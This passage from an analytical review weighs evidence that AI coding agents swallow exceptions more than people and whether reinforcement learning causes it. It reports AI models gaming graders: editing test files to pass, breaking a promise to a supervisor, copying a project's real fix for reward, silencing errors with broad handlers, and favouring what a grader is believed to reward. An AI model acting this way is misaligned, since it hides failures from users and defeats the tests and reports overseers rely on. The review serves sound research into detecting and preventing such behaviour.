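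The second study, a pilot, compared 300 files from agents' pull requests with 300 human-written files, 100 in each language. The human-written files came from repositories with no commits after 2021. The agent files came from the dataset in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which covers 932,791 pull requests by five agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. The dataset ends in August 2025, so it contains nothing from models released since.

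For the third study, Parris built a new human sample from 1,636 candidate files in pull requests. A matching program paired them with agent files by language and length and took at most four human files from any repository. This left 955 human files and 955 agent files.

The table gives the number of high-severity findings per file.

| Language | Pilot, agents | Pilot, people | Third study, agents | Third study, people |
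|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| All | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.435 | 0.242 |

In the pilot, the agents' higher rate came from JavaScript alone. The rates were nearly equal in Python, and people had the higher rate in TypeScript. However, 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in the human TypeScript sample came from a single file, and without it the human rate falls to 0.10. In the third study, agents had the higher rate in all three languages, and their overall rate was 1.8 times the human rate.

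Parris credits the better human sample with resolving the ambiguity over TypeScript. Judging from the table, the new agent sample seems to have mattered at least as much. In Python, the human rate barely changed, while the agent rate rose from 0.11 to 0.293. In TypeScript, an agent rate of 0.15 would still have been below the new human rate of 0.224. Both agent samples came from the same dataset, so the result evidently depends a good deal on which files a researcher samples.

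### More handlers or worse ones

High-severity findings cover several kinds of problem. For exception handling alone (check C03), the third study lists 263 failures in agent files and 185 in human files. These are probably counts of files that failed the check. If so, 27.5% of agent files and 19.4% of human files had a problem with exception handling. The counts for C04, the check for scattered fallbacks, support this reading. In Parris's audit of the six systems, all the low-severity findings came from C04. The third study lists 33 failures of C04 in agent files but 65 low-severity findings, which makes sense if some files contained several.

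A larger number of ordinary handlers could produce this gap. If a file has n handlers and each has the same independent chance p of failing the check, then:

share of files that fail = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5.2% for both people and agents, and people write four handlers per file while agents write six, the formula gives 19% for people and 27% for agents, almost exactly what Parris found. These handler counts are invented, and the real ones could be quite different. But the example shows that Parris could have gotten these results even if agents' individual handlers are no worse than people's. Because Parris matched the files by length, the agents would then be writing more handlers in the same amount of code, which is what Karpathy complained about.

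The gap also does not extend to the checks for ambiguous results. Agents had 30 failures on C06 and people had 32. On C04, agents had 33 and people had 35. Parris's published comparison gives no figures for C01. So the study supports the claim that agents' files swallow more exceptions, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they mislead their callers more often.

Some features of the design weaken even the first claim. Parris wrote the hypothesis, the checks and the scanner, and does not report having people verify a sample of the findings. The severities follow fixed rules of thumb. Parris matched files by language and length but not by what the programs do, so the agent sample could contain more code that calls databases and networks, where any programmer would write more handlers. The agent files came from 135 repositories and the human files from 279, so a few projects' habits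 have more influence on the agent results. A file in an agent's pull request can also contain older lines written by people, and AIRA cannot distinguish them from the agent's lines.

None of these problems necessarily biases the comparison toward agents or people. Of the published studies, this one comes closest to addressing the question, and an independent team should repeat it and count the handlers.

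### When a language model did the scanning

Parris also asked a language model, MiniMax-M2, to apply the checks to part of the largest business system. The prompts were cut short when the model checked whole repositories, so its results for three single files are more reliable.

| File | Findings by the scanner | Findings by the model | Checks the scanner failed | Of those, checks the model passed |
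|---|---|---|---|---|
| critic_infrastructure.py | 34 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| deliberation.py | 26 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| startup.py | 29 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The model passed 17 of the 22 checks that the scanner had marked as failed. Parris interprets this as the same tendency to suppress failures, in a model that reviews code instead of writing it.

Another possible explanation is that the reviewer understood what some handlers were for and so passed code that a rule would flag. Nobody labelled the three files independently, so the comparison shows that the two methods disagree but not which was right. Reporting nothing in two of the files does look suspiciously lenient, though. A fairer test would be to plant known failures among harmless handlers and check which ones each method reports.

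### Broad handlers in 300,000 agent commits

A much larger study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), shows that broad handlers are common in agents' Python code. It covers 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Each commit carried an explicit trace of one of five AI tools, such as an agent's name or email address in the author field.

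The researchers ran static analysis on each changed file as it stood before and after the commit. They matched warnings between the two versions if they had the same rule and message and were on nearly the same line, because edits higher in the file can shift old code. They counted a warning as introduced if it had no match in the earlier version and was on a line the commit had changed. This separates handlers the agent wrote from those already in the file, which AIRA cannot do.

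They found 484,366 introduced issues, including 41,374 broad handlers in Python. Broad handlers made up 14.9% of the Python issues, more than any other rule, followed by unused arguments at 8.8%. In one commit to ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a bare handler containing only "pass" around the code that loads a metadata file. If the file was damaged, the program would carry on without reporting it. The project fixed the handler within hours.

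Liu and colleagues did not analyse human commits in the same way, so there is no human figure to compare with theirs. The 14.9% is a share of all Python issues, so it also depends on how often agents break other rules. If the agents had left no unused arguments, the same 41,374 handlers would have made up 16.3% of the issues. The study doesn't report how many exception handlers the agents wrote in total, so we can't tell what share of them these 41,374 were.

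Two researchers checked 99 of the reported issues and judged 85.9% to be genuine. That figure covers every type of issue, so the precision for broad handlers could be higher or lower. The reported recall of 100% doesn't account for missed cases, because the sample contained only issues that the tools had already found. A correctly reported broad handler may still be harmless, like the one in the server loop.

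Agents also remove code smells, the category that includes broad handlers. Their commits removed 439,817 and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069, or less than 2% of the number introduced. The reduction may partly reflect the counting method, since removals were counted anywhere in a file but introductions only on changed lines. Liu and colleagues do not report the net change for each rule, so the number of broad handlers could have gone up or down.

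### A smaller total and a larger share

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI code against a human baseline in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for comments that credit an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT", and identified the function or file each comment described. For each piece of AI code, they looked for up to two pieces of human code in the same repository and language, preferably in a nearby folder and within 20% of its length. The human code had to predate the repository's first visible use of AI.

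CodeQL raised fewer alerts per thousand lines for the AI code (10.04) than for the human code (13.56). But CWE-390 (ignored errors) and CWE-248 (uncaught exceptions) made up larger shares of the AI alerts.

A larger share of a smaller total need not be a higher rate:

alerts of one kind per 1,000 lines = all alerts per 1,000 lines × share of that kind

As a hypothetical example, if a category made up 3% of the human alerts and 4% of the AI alerts, its rate would be 0.41 per thousand lines for human code and 0.40 for AI code. The AI rate is higher only if the category's share of AI alerts is at least 1.35 times its share of human alerts. Unrelated alerts also account for part of the shift in shares. Two categories of unused or ineffective code made up 51.0% of the human alerts but only 44.6% of the AI alerts, which raises the combined share of all other categories among the AI alerts.

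The two exception categories should not be added together, because they are opposite faults. CWE-390 covers code that swallows an exception, while CWE-248 covers code that lets one escape with no handler above it, which may crash the program but does not conceal the failure. An agent that wrapped every call in an empty handler would trigger fewer CWE-248 alerts and more CWE-390 alerts. Mao and colleagues find both shares higher in AI code, which suggests that AI code has misplaced handlers as well as too many.

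These results may not apply to agents, since most of the comments credit general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, and people chose and edited the code before saving it. Developers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may also review its code more carefully than those who don't.

### The same function from a person and a model

Another fair comparison is to have models write their own versions of functions that people have already written. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) used 285,249 Python and 221,795 Java functions from public repositories. Three models wrote a version of each function from its description and opening line. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added 280,518 functions in C.

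In Java, people wrote more handlers for generic exceptions per function than any of the models did. PMD found 9,749 of these handlers in the human functions, where they were the fifth most frequent problem. They were not among the five most frequent problems for any model, so the models' counts can be no higher than about 7,000 for ChatGPT, 9,000 for DeepSeek-Coder and 6,000 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

The result per line is less clear because the human functions were longer, averaging 14.1 lines against 9.0 for ChatGPT. People wrote 3.1 broad handlers per thousand lines and ChatGPT wrote at most 3.5, so ChatGPT's rate could be higher or lower than the human one.

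The same ranking suggests the opposite for a different kind of handler. DeepSeek-Coder's Java functions drew about 14,000 warnings for printing a stack trace, as the unfinished handlers that Java editors insert do. The human-written functions must have drawn fewer than 9,749 of these warnings, because the warning was not among their five most common. In C, where many functions signal failure through their return value, DeepSeek-Coder ignored such values 17,010 times. The human code and the other models' code each had at most 7,583 problems in the whole category that includes ignored return values.

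The Python results provide less evidence about swallowing. The fifth most frequent Pylint warning for human functions, with 10,108 cases, concerned handlers that raise a new exception without attaching the original. This loses information about the cause, but the caller still learns of the failure. The warning is not among the five most frequent for any of the models, but DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder could still have produced it more often than humans did, because their fifth-ranked warnings occurred 13,000 and 31,000 times.

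Broad handlers were not in the human top five for Python either. If the researchers kept Pylint's rule for broad handlers, it produced at most 2.4% of the human warnings, compared with 14.9% in agents' commits. But almost half of the human warnings came from one rule about access to protected members. Without that rule, the maximum would be 4.5%. The two studies also used different sets of rules and different kinds of code, so the remaining gap doesn't measure how agents differ from people.

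All three models were also old by 2026 standards. The ChatGPT version dated from April 2023, and none of the models could run code or see the rest of the project. Improta and colleagues briefly tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 functions chosen because they tended to cause problems. About two-thirds of the versions it wrote had defects, but that figure covers defects of every kind.

### Handlers that are missing

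Complaints about agents concern handlers that should not be there, but several researchers report missing handlers. Improta and colleagues think the models' functions are shorter partly because they omit error handling and input checks. The researchers are interpreting the functions' lengths, since they did not count handlers.

In Cotroneo and colleagues' security results for Python, the human functions had 13,157 findings under CWE-754, which covers code that fails to check for unusual conditions. ChatGPT's had 1,539 and Qwen2.5-Coder's had 8,214. Cotroneo and colleagues took the human figure as confirmation that people often leave out exception handling. Per thousand lines, however, ChatGPT did much better than people, with about 0.8 findings compared with 3.6, and Qwen2.5-Coder did slightly worse, with about 4.0.

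*Seeker* presents five cooperating agents that add exception handling to code. It lists three failures: not noticing that code is fragile, catching the wrong exception, and handling the exception badly. It describes these failures as widespread in real repositories, so people make them too.

*CatchAll* tests models more directly. Its larger benchmark contains 120,000 blocks of exception-handling code from 3,200 Android projects. A model receives code that needs protection and must choose the exception type and write the handler. *CatchAll*'s method gives the model information about the calls that lead to the code and about how other projects handle similar exceptions. With this information, models correctly predicted the intent of the handler in 60.1% of cases, compared with 48.0% for the best earlier method. On a smaller set of tasks with tests, 29% of the handlers passed on the first attempt,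 compared with 25%.

These scores show that models often write the wrong handler even when told where to put one. They do not show how often a model overlooks code that needs a handler, because the task identifies that code. A low score also does not always mean that a failure was hidden. In an example from the WordPress app for Android, the developers had used a fallback, while one of the earlier methods wrote a handler that caught the right exception type but only re-raised it. *CatchAll* treats this as a failure to recover, although the exception would still have reached the caller.

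An agent can add a handler where it does harm and omit one where it is needed, all in the same file. It might put a broad handler around a price lookup, hiding an exception that would have exposed a misspelled table name, and leave a telemetry call unhandled, so that a brief network fault can stop a customer's order. A person who handled the telemetry error and let the lookup fail would have written far better code with the same number of handlers.

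### Comparing agents and people on the same task

To make the missing measurement, researchers could take bugs that both developers and agents have fixed, count the handlers each added, then make the guarded operations fail and check which handlers hide the failure from the caller. They could report the result per task, per thousand lines and per handler.

Benchmarks built from real repairs already provide agent and developer patches for the same problems. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) compares 6,728 agent patches with 470 developer patches for the same set of problems. Outside test files, the typical agent patch changes 1.09 times as many lines as the developer's, so length would distort a comparison of handlers much less than it does for Stack Overflow answers. By the study's measure, about 11% of the agents' code was unneeded, against 14% of the developers'. Agents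 therefore do not seem to add more surplus code than developers in general, though they may still add more surplus handlers.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) comes closer to counting handlers. It uses a language model to explain why an agent's successful patch is longer than the developer's, and one of the possible reasons is "overly defensive" code, such as an extra try block or a handler that catches too much. This method can find needless handlers only in the agent's patch, not in the developer's, because it selects agent patches that are longer and assumes that the developer's version is ideal.

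Extra handlers can matter even if each one is as good as a person's. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, developers would accept 38% of runs with such work without changes, compared with 78% of runs without it. The benchmark covers more than exception handling, and the developers judged only agents' work, so it doesn't show whether people do less unnecessary defensive work.

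Files written by agents probably contain more swallowed exceptions than files of the same length written by people, though the evidence for this is mainly Parris's third study. It is still unknown whether an agent's handler is more likely than a person's to swallow an exception, because none of the comparisons in the table is per handler.

| Study | Unit | Human baseline | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
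| *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* | Samples with any error handling | Stack Overflow answers to the same tasks | More in model code; nearly equal per line |
| Parris, six systems | Total findings | None | No comparison |
| Parris, pilot | High-severity findings per file | 300 files from inactive repositories | More in agent files overall; parity in Python |
| Parris, third study | High-severity findings per file; C03 failures | 955 files matched by language and length | More in agent files on both measures |
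| Liu and colleagues | Broad handlers as a share of Python issues | None | No comparison |
| Mao and colleagues | CWE-390 as a share of alerts | Earlier code from the same repositories | Larger share in AI code; fewer alerts overall |
| Cotroneo and colleagues, Java | Broad handlers per function | The original human functions | Fewer in model code; unclear per line |
| Improta and colleagues, Java | Printed stack traces per function | The original human functions | More from DeepSeek-Coder |

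## Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

Even a firm finding that agents swallow more exceptions than people would not show that RL taught them to. A model learns first from public text, then from sample answers that it is trained to imitate (instruction tuning), and then from RL. When it works as an agent, it also follows a prompt that its developers wrote. The gap between its rate of swallowing and the human rate is the sum of what each of these contributes:

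agent − human = (base model − human) + (instruction-tuned − base model) + (after RL − instruction-tuned) + (with the agent's prompt − without it)

Comparing agents with people measures only the total difference between them, not how much of it RL caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people swallow the exception in 20% of their handlers, a base model in 26%, the instruction-tuned model in 33%, the same model after RL in 30%, and the finished agent in 35%. The agent's rate is 15 percentage points above people's, even though RL lowered the model's rate by three percentage points. Comparing last year's agent with this year's doesn't isolate the effect of RL either, because a company that changes its RL between models may well change the data and the prompt too.

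### A test of what models believe about graders

The closest evidence about RL itself comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published in July 2026. They tested whether RL makes a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes its grader rewards, a tendency they call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to spot because a reward-seeking model behaves like a helpful one whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. They used four checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

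To separate the two, the researchers briefly finetuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy's documents implied that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with try blocks while users prefer assertions, and the other's implied the reverse. The surveys and statistics in these documents are fictional, so they aren't evidence of what graders or developers prefer. The documents never showed a model writing code in either style, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often each wrote try blocks.

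The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's because simpler trials had failed. In one trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too.

The three features were try blocks, list comprehensions instead of loops, and double instead of single quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues define defensive code as code that catches specific exceptions and returns a fallback value, and the opposite as code that stops with an assertion or an exception. They treat the choice as a neutral matter of style, although a fallback value can conceal a failure.

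For each feature, the researchers measured this gap:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it)

Here logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which allows fair averaging of features with different starting rates. The other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law. The researchers also set these three against one another. To cover every pairing, they finetuned 36 models per checkpoint, then ran each model on 14 sets of coding tasks.

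The average gap in favour of the grader, taken over the three features and all 14 sets, grew during RL. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against OpenAI's leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise not to use a tool | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
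| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises done as an agent | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| All 14 sets together | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The overall probabilities for pairings without the grader were 0.623, 0.835 and 0.980. The last, for users against EU law, suggests a change there too, but the researchers describe all such changes as small. The evidence is weak for the programming exercises, which most resemble a coding agent's ordinary work. Ten of the 14 sets place the code inside a moral or safety conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report.

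The gap could rise for reasons other than reward-seeking. For instance, responses from later checkpoints mentioned the invented documents more often in their reasoning. Among the fifth of responses with the longest reasoning on the ten conflict sets, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%. When the researchers kept only responses that recalled the documents correctly, the probability that the gap grew was still at least 0.997 for each grader pairing. But this check rests on little data, because it discarded nearly 99% or more of the first checkpoint's responses on each conflict set.

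The result was different when the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead of training it into the model. Both the first and last checkpoints favoured that preference, but the last did not do so consistently more than the first. The researchers think later checkpoints more often treated the situation as a possible test, and they also found that the last checkpoint followed instructions less well in general. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers trust the method that showed the rise they had predicted.

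### What the study shows about try blocks

Højmark and colleagues publish only the average of the three features for the o3 checkpoints, not a separate curve for try blocks. In other models they tested, a side that won strongly on one feature tended to win strongly on the others, so try blocks probably contributed to the rise. However, each of those correlations is based on only three pairings.

They did measure how often each o3 checkpoint wrote try blocks before any finetuning, on 100 short Python tasks. They describe all four checkpoints as "similarly close to the edge" (close to 0% or 100%). If the rates were all near the same end, RL changed the use of try blocks little on these tasks, which is modest evidence against the view that RL teaches the habit. The evidence isn't decisive because a rate near an edge has little room to move further in that direction, and the first checkpoint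 had already been through some RL. The tasks were also very simple, such as picking the names that start with A from a list, and seldom involved anything like a database that might fail.

The gap between the two belief conditions can grow without the model writing more try blocks overall. Suppose an early checkpoint writes try blocks in 60% of its answers when it believes the grader favors them and in 40% when it believes the grader favors assertions. A later checkpoint writes them in 80% and 20%. The gap in log-odds has grown from 0.81 to 2.77, but the average of the two rates is still 50%. Greater sensitivity to the grader would produce more try blocks only in a model that believes graders favor them, and fewer in a model that believes graders favor code that fails openly. The study implants such beliefs and does not establish which of them o3 held beforehand.

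Another experiment in the paper shows how useful the rate before finetuning can be. The model must promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The last checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after finetuning on documents that said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time after finetuning on documents that said it rewarded honesty. The first checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. Before finetuning, the last checkpoint broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so it already behaved as if finishing the task mattered most. A similar comparison for try blocks, on tasks where operations do fail, would be much more informative about developers' complaints.

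The researchers also studied two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained with RL to pass unit tests. Both learned to cheat by editing the test files. For these models, the researchers report try blocks separately. On short Python tasks, the gap in favour of the grader was much larger in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b than in the original, and it also grew in Kimi. On the promise task, however, both versions of Kimi wrote almost no try blocks, whatever the documents said about the grader. So RL can teach a model to cheat on tests without teaching it to write exception handlers. This may be because a model that can rewrite the tests gains nothing more by swallowing an exception.

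This study also examines a different route from the earlier reward arithmetic, in which training strengthens whatever handlers appear in passing attempts, whether or not the model represents a grader. A model could pick up the habit that way and show no gap in this experiment. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that a model which has come to believe graders favor try blocks may write more of them, and that RL can strengthen this response. It does not show whether ordinary RL raises the rate.

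### The experiment that would settle it

A direct experiment would compare the base model, the instruction-tuned model and several RL checkpoints from one model family, using identical tasks, prompts and sampling settings. Base models usually cannot work as agents, so the shared tasks would have to be simpler, such as completing a half-written file. The later models could also do full repairs.

The researchers would start the two RL runs proposed earlier from the instruction-tuned copy, grading one with weak tests and the other with strong ones. Because both runs begin with the same model, the final difference between them estimates the effect of the tests. Each run would need several repetitions, since two runs can differ by chance. Højmark and colleagues list relying on a single RL run as a limitation of their own study.

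Starting RL from the base model would better isolate the effect of RL, but it may not work. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026), which trains small models to write secure scripts, reports trying this with the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and stopping early because the intermediate results were so bad. The researchers concluded that a model needs some competence at a task before RL can help. If RL starts from an instruction-tuned model instead, the instruction-tuning examples also need checking. If another model wrote them after its own RL training, they could pass on a habit that model learned from RL.

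For each copy, the researchers would record the number of handlers per file and the share that hide a failure. They should include unsuccessful attempts, because later copies solve more tasks and a count of successes alone would compare different problems. To detect a rise from 20% to 25% in the share that swallow, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, they would need about this many handlers from each copy:

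n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

In practice they would need more, because handlers written for the same task tend to be alike.

| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Swallowing rises under weak tests but not under strong ones | Rewards from tests teach it |
| It rises equally under both | Some other effect of RL, such as a drift towards longer code |
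| It rises at instruction tuning and then stays level | The sample answers teach it |
| It matches comparable human code in the base model and stays level | Copying |
| Handlers per file rise, but the share that swallow does not | Training adds handlers without making each one worse |

Before doing the second run, which takes a lot of compute, a laboratory that has kept the attempts from an ordinary RL run could do a test that takes much less. It could take the attempts that passed, remove their handlers so that exceptions get through, and run the grading tests again. The share that now fail would show how many passes depended on a handler. This would overstate the reward for hiding failures, because some of those handlers would be legitimate and an agent that had seen the exception might have fixed its cause. If almost nothing failed, the tests could hardly have reinforced the habit.

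Researchers have run experiments with parts of this design. Kim and colleagues track reward hacking, which includes some broad exception handlers, across checkpoints of their small agent. *Lightweight Yet Secure* compares a model after supervised finetuning with versions given one to five further rounds of RL, though it measures how well they repair scripts. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes RL on single answers, scored by unit tests, from RL on long agent sessions. Checkpoints saved between two such stages could show which stage changes error handling.

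*CodeMidas* (2026) comes closest to the right kind of measurement. It compares a coding agent's habits early and late in RL, and finds that the agent later explored projects more and used a wider range of commands to check its work. The share of its code that had first appeared in its reasoning also rose, from 0.358 to 0.629. So habits can change a great deal during RL, and searching the same sessions for exception handlers would take little extra work. The change in checking could reduce swallowing, since more checks expose more tracebacks. Because code written for the same task tends to be similar, *CodeMidas* resamples whole tasks when it calculates its margins of error.

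*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) tracks six aspects of the code that models write while solving mathematics problems, at successive points in RL. One is the share of code blocks that run without errors. A block that swallows an exception also runs without errors, so an increase in this share doesn't show whether the models are writing better code or more exception handlers.

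### Changing the reward

Developers can try a different reward before they know the cause. A reward that penalises swallowed exceptions might reduce them even if the model learned the habit from public code, so a reduction would not show that the old reward caused the problem.

Rewarding clean code fails badly on its own. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve code from language models. In one, a model whose RL reward measured only code quality learned to produce programs that were empty or contained only comments. A reward that only subtracts points for broad exception handlers would give an empty file full marks, because the file contains none. Kadam reports that stronger studies count quality only for code that passes its tests, then evaluate the result with a tool not used in the reward.

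Kadam's own experiment shows why the independent tool is needed. The experiment used two versions of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4. The reward required code to pass its tests and trigger no warnings from a set of analysers, including Pylint and Bandit, which both have rules against careless handlers. For a fair comparison, the untrained models also produced four answers per task, and the same analysers helped choose the best.

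| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no RL | 26.5 | 28.9 |
| Best of four answers, no RL | 19.2 | 20.7 |
| Best of four answers, after RL | 12.9 | 14.0 |

Reinforcement learning cut the number of issues the analysers reported by about a third compared with choosing among four answers. On measures that didn't depend on the analysers (code complexity, a language model's rating and security tests), seven of the eight differences were within the margin of error. The issue totals cover every kind of issue, so the number of exception handlers could have risen or fallen. But we would expect these results if the models had learned to avoid warnings more than to write better code.

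A different approach is to reward an admitted failure more than a hidden one. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an agent that reports that it cannot find the fault gets 0, the same as one whose repair fails the tests. Submitting any repair with even a 1% chance of passing, including a handler that only silences the exception, therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting failure. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount k in between for a "fallback". By this they mean a safe way to stop, such as saying "I don't know", undoing changes or handing the task to another model, rather than a default value. If k is 0.4, attempting the task has a higher expected reward than stopping only when the chance of success is above 40%.

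Simply adding this middle reward to standard RL proved fragile. Arora and colleagues tried it on a maze with a difficult goal and an easy-to-reach safe square. With k at 0.1 in one standard method, the model almost stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, it made some progress and then stalled. At every value tested from 0.3 up, it soon went to the safe square every time and never learned to solve the maze. Once every attempt in a group ends there, the update is zero.

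Their remedy is to maximise a different quantity, in which P(success) and P(error) are the model's chances of each result:

(1 − k) × log P(success) + k × log(1 − P(error))

Suppose k is 0.4 and a model takes the safe option 99% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and never makes an error. If its success rate doubles to 2%, its average reward rises by only 0.006, but the new quantity rises by 0.42. Because of the logarithm, training strongly encourages the model to keep attempting the task.

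On problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a model given no reward for abstaining answered 79.1% wrongly. The most cautious setting cut that to 8.9%, but correct answers also fell by 3.1 percentage points. The first model can have solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so this was a drop of at least one in seven of its correct answers. That is a real loss, but perhaps an acceptable one where wrong answers do damage.

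Arora and colleagues tested mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper, not code. In mathematics, a grader can recognise "I don't know" in the text of an answer. In code, the grader would have to make an operation fail and check whether the program reports the failure to the caller. The reward would also have to discourage programs from reporting failure when they could have succeeded, since a function that raises an exception on every call never hides a failure.

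A grader for the shop's code might therefore cut the database connection and require an exception, then cut the telemetry connection and require the order to go through. A model that always swallows exceptions, or never does, would fail one of these checks. Developers should still expect loopholes. *Lightweight Yet Secure* reports several forms of reward hacking that appeared while its researchers were adjusting their reward, and recommends reading the model's output at intermediate checkpoints because nobody gets such a reward right at the first attempt.

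## Telling concealment from ordinary error handling in an agent's patch

A reviewer of an agent's patch has to decide which of its exception handlers hide a failure. Most of them probably don't, so an alarm is hard to trust even if the rule behind it is fairly accurate.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that an agent writes 1,000 handlers and 5% of them conceal a failure. A rule flags 90% of the concealing handlers and 25% of the others. All three percentages are assumptions, because no study has measured them. The result is:

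concealing handlers flagged = 50 × 0.90 = 45

other handlers flagged = 950 × 0.25 = 237.5

precision = 45 / (45 + 237.5) = 16%

About five alarms in six are false, because ordinary handlers outnumber concealing ones by 19 to 1. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise precision to 27%, while catching every concealing handler would raise it only to 17%.

A second signal can do much more. One candidate is the handler's position, since an agent that wants to silence a reported error may put a handler around the very line that raised it. Suppose that 60% of the flagged concealing handlers are in that position, but only 3% of the other flagged handlers. The signal is then 20 times likelier under concealment, and it multiplies the odds by 20:

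odds before = 45 / 237.5 = 0.19

odds after = 0.19 × 20 = 3.8, or a precision of 79%

The factor of 20 is also an assumption, and it has to hold among handlers that the first rule has already flagged. A second rule that also matches the word "Exception" would add little. Requiring both signals improves precision, but a reviewer who looks only at handlers with both sees just 27 of the 50 concealing ones. The position signal is also useless for new features, where nobody has reported an error.

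### FrogNano as a worked case

Kim and colleagues faced the same numerical problem when they searched for reward hacking by their small agent, FrogNano. They first used rules to search each run's commands, edits and closing claims for anything suspicious. Three language models then judged the flagged runs, using the bug report, the agent's patch, the project's own fix and the suspicious commands. Each model voted "hack", "clean" or "unclear", and had to quote evidence for every hack it confirmed. The models agreed on 93% of the judgements.

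The rubric's code for "broad exception swallowing", RH15, covers broad handlers that silence the reported error but not narrow handlers that fit the cause. The judge must ignore the throwaway scripts agents write to reproduce a bug, which are full of broad handlers but are never part of the patch. The judge also may not confirm a hack merely because the patch differs from the project's own fix.

A broad handler around the misspelled query meets this definition. Two other patches would hide failures without meeting it:

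- A handler that catches only ProgrammingError and returns 0 hides the same misspelling, but it isn't broad.
- A broad handler in a newly written feature may hide future failures, but it suppresses nothing that anyone has reported.

RH15 therefore suits a benchmark of bug reports better than it suits everyday product code.

The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and the judge confirmed 31 of those as hacks, a precision of 5.7% across all kinds of hack. If those 31 were the only hacks, the rules wrongly flagged about 21% of the honest runs, slightly better than the 25% in the invented example. Precision was still lower than in the example because hacks were rarer, at 1.2% of runs. Adding a signal that is 20 times more likely to appear in a hacked run than in an honest one would raise precision to 55%, compared with 79% in the example.

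Kim and colleagues report the confirmed rate inconsistently, as 2.5% in the main text and 3.07% in a figure caption. The 31 runs are the safest basis for a calculation because the paper includes the counts behind them. The researchers also state in the main text that no hack succeeded, but they describe a "confirmed effective" one in an appendix. In that run, the agent was repairing a bug in Django, a Python web framework. It downloaded the project's real fix from GitHub, submitted the same change and received the full reward.

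FrogNano carefully defines a swallowed bug report but gives no rate for it, because it does not report RH15 separately from the total. The most common confirmed hack was weakening a graded test. The detector's recall is also unknown, since the judge saw only flagged runs. The judge was also told that most of those runs were false positives and that a wrong accusation was worse than an abstention.

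### Comparing the patch with the old code and with a reference fix

A reviewer can first set aside handlers that were already in the file, as Liu and colleagues did by matching warnings before and after each commit. The next comparison is of behaviour. On the old code, the steps in the bug report raise a ProgrammingError. On the new code they don't, but that is equally true of a repair and of a handler that silences the error. Taking the new handler out and repeating the steps separates the two:

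| What the patch does | Whole patch | Patch without its handler |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the table name | No exception | No handler to remove |
| Adds a broad handler | No exception | ProgrammingError |
| Does both | No exception | No exception |

In the last row, the handler isn't hiding the reported fault, though it may hide a later one. The middle row calls for some judgement. If the reported fault is a connection that occasionally drops, catching the exception and retrying may be the right repair, and the exception will come back as soon as somebody removes the handler.

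A new exception can also appear after a good repair. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which tests agents on operating system kernel crashes, describes patches that fixed the original crash and let the program run on into an older, separate bug. It also describes patches that return early so that the kernel never reaches the check that failed. These suppress the symptom much as a broad handler does, but a rule that looks for exception handlers would miss them.

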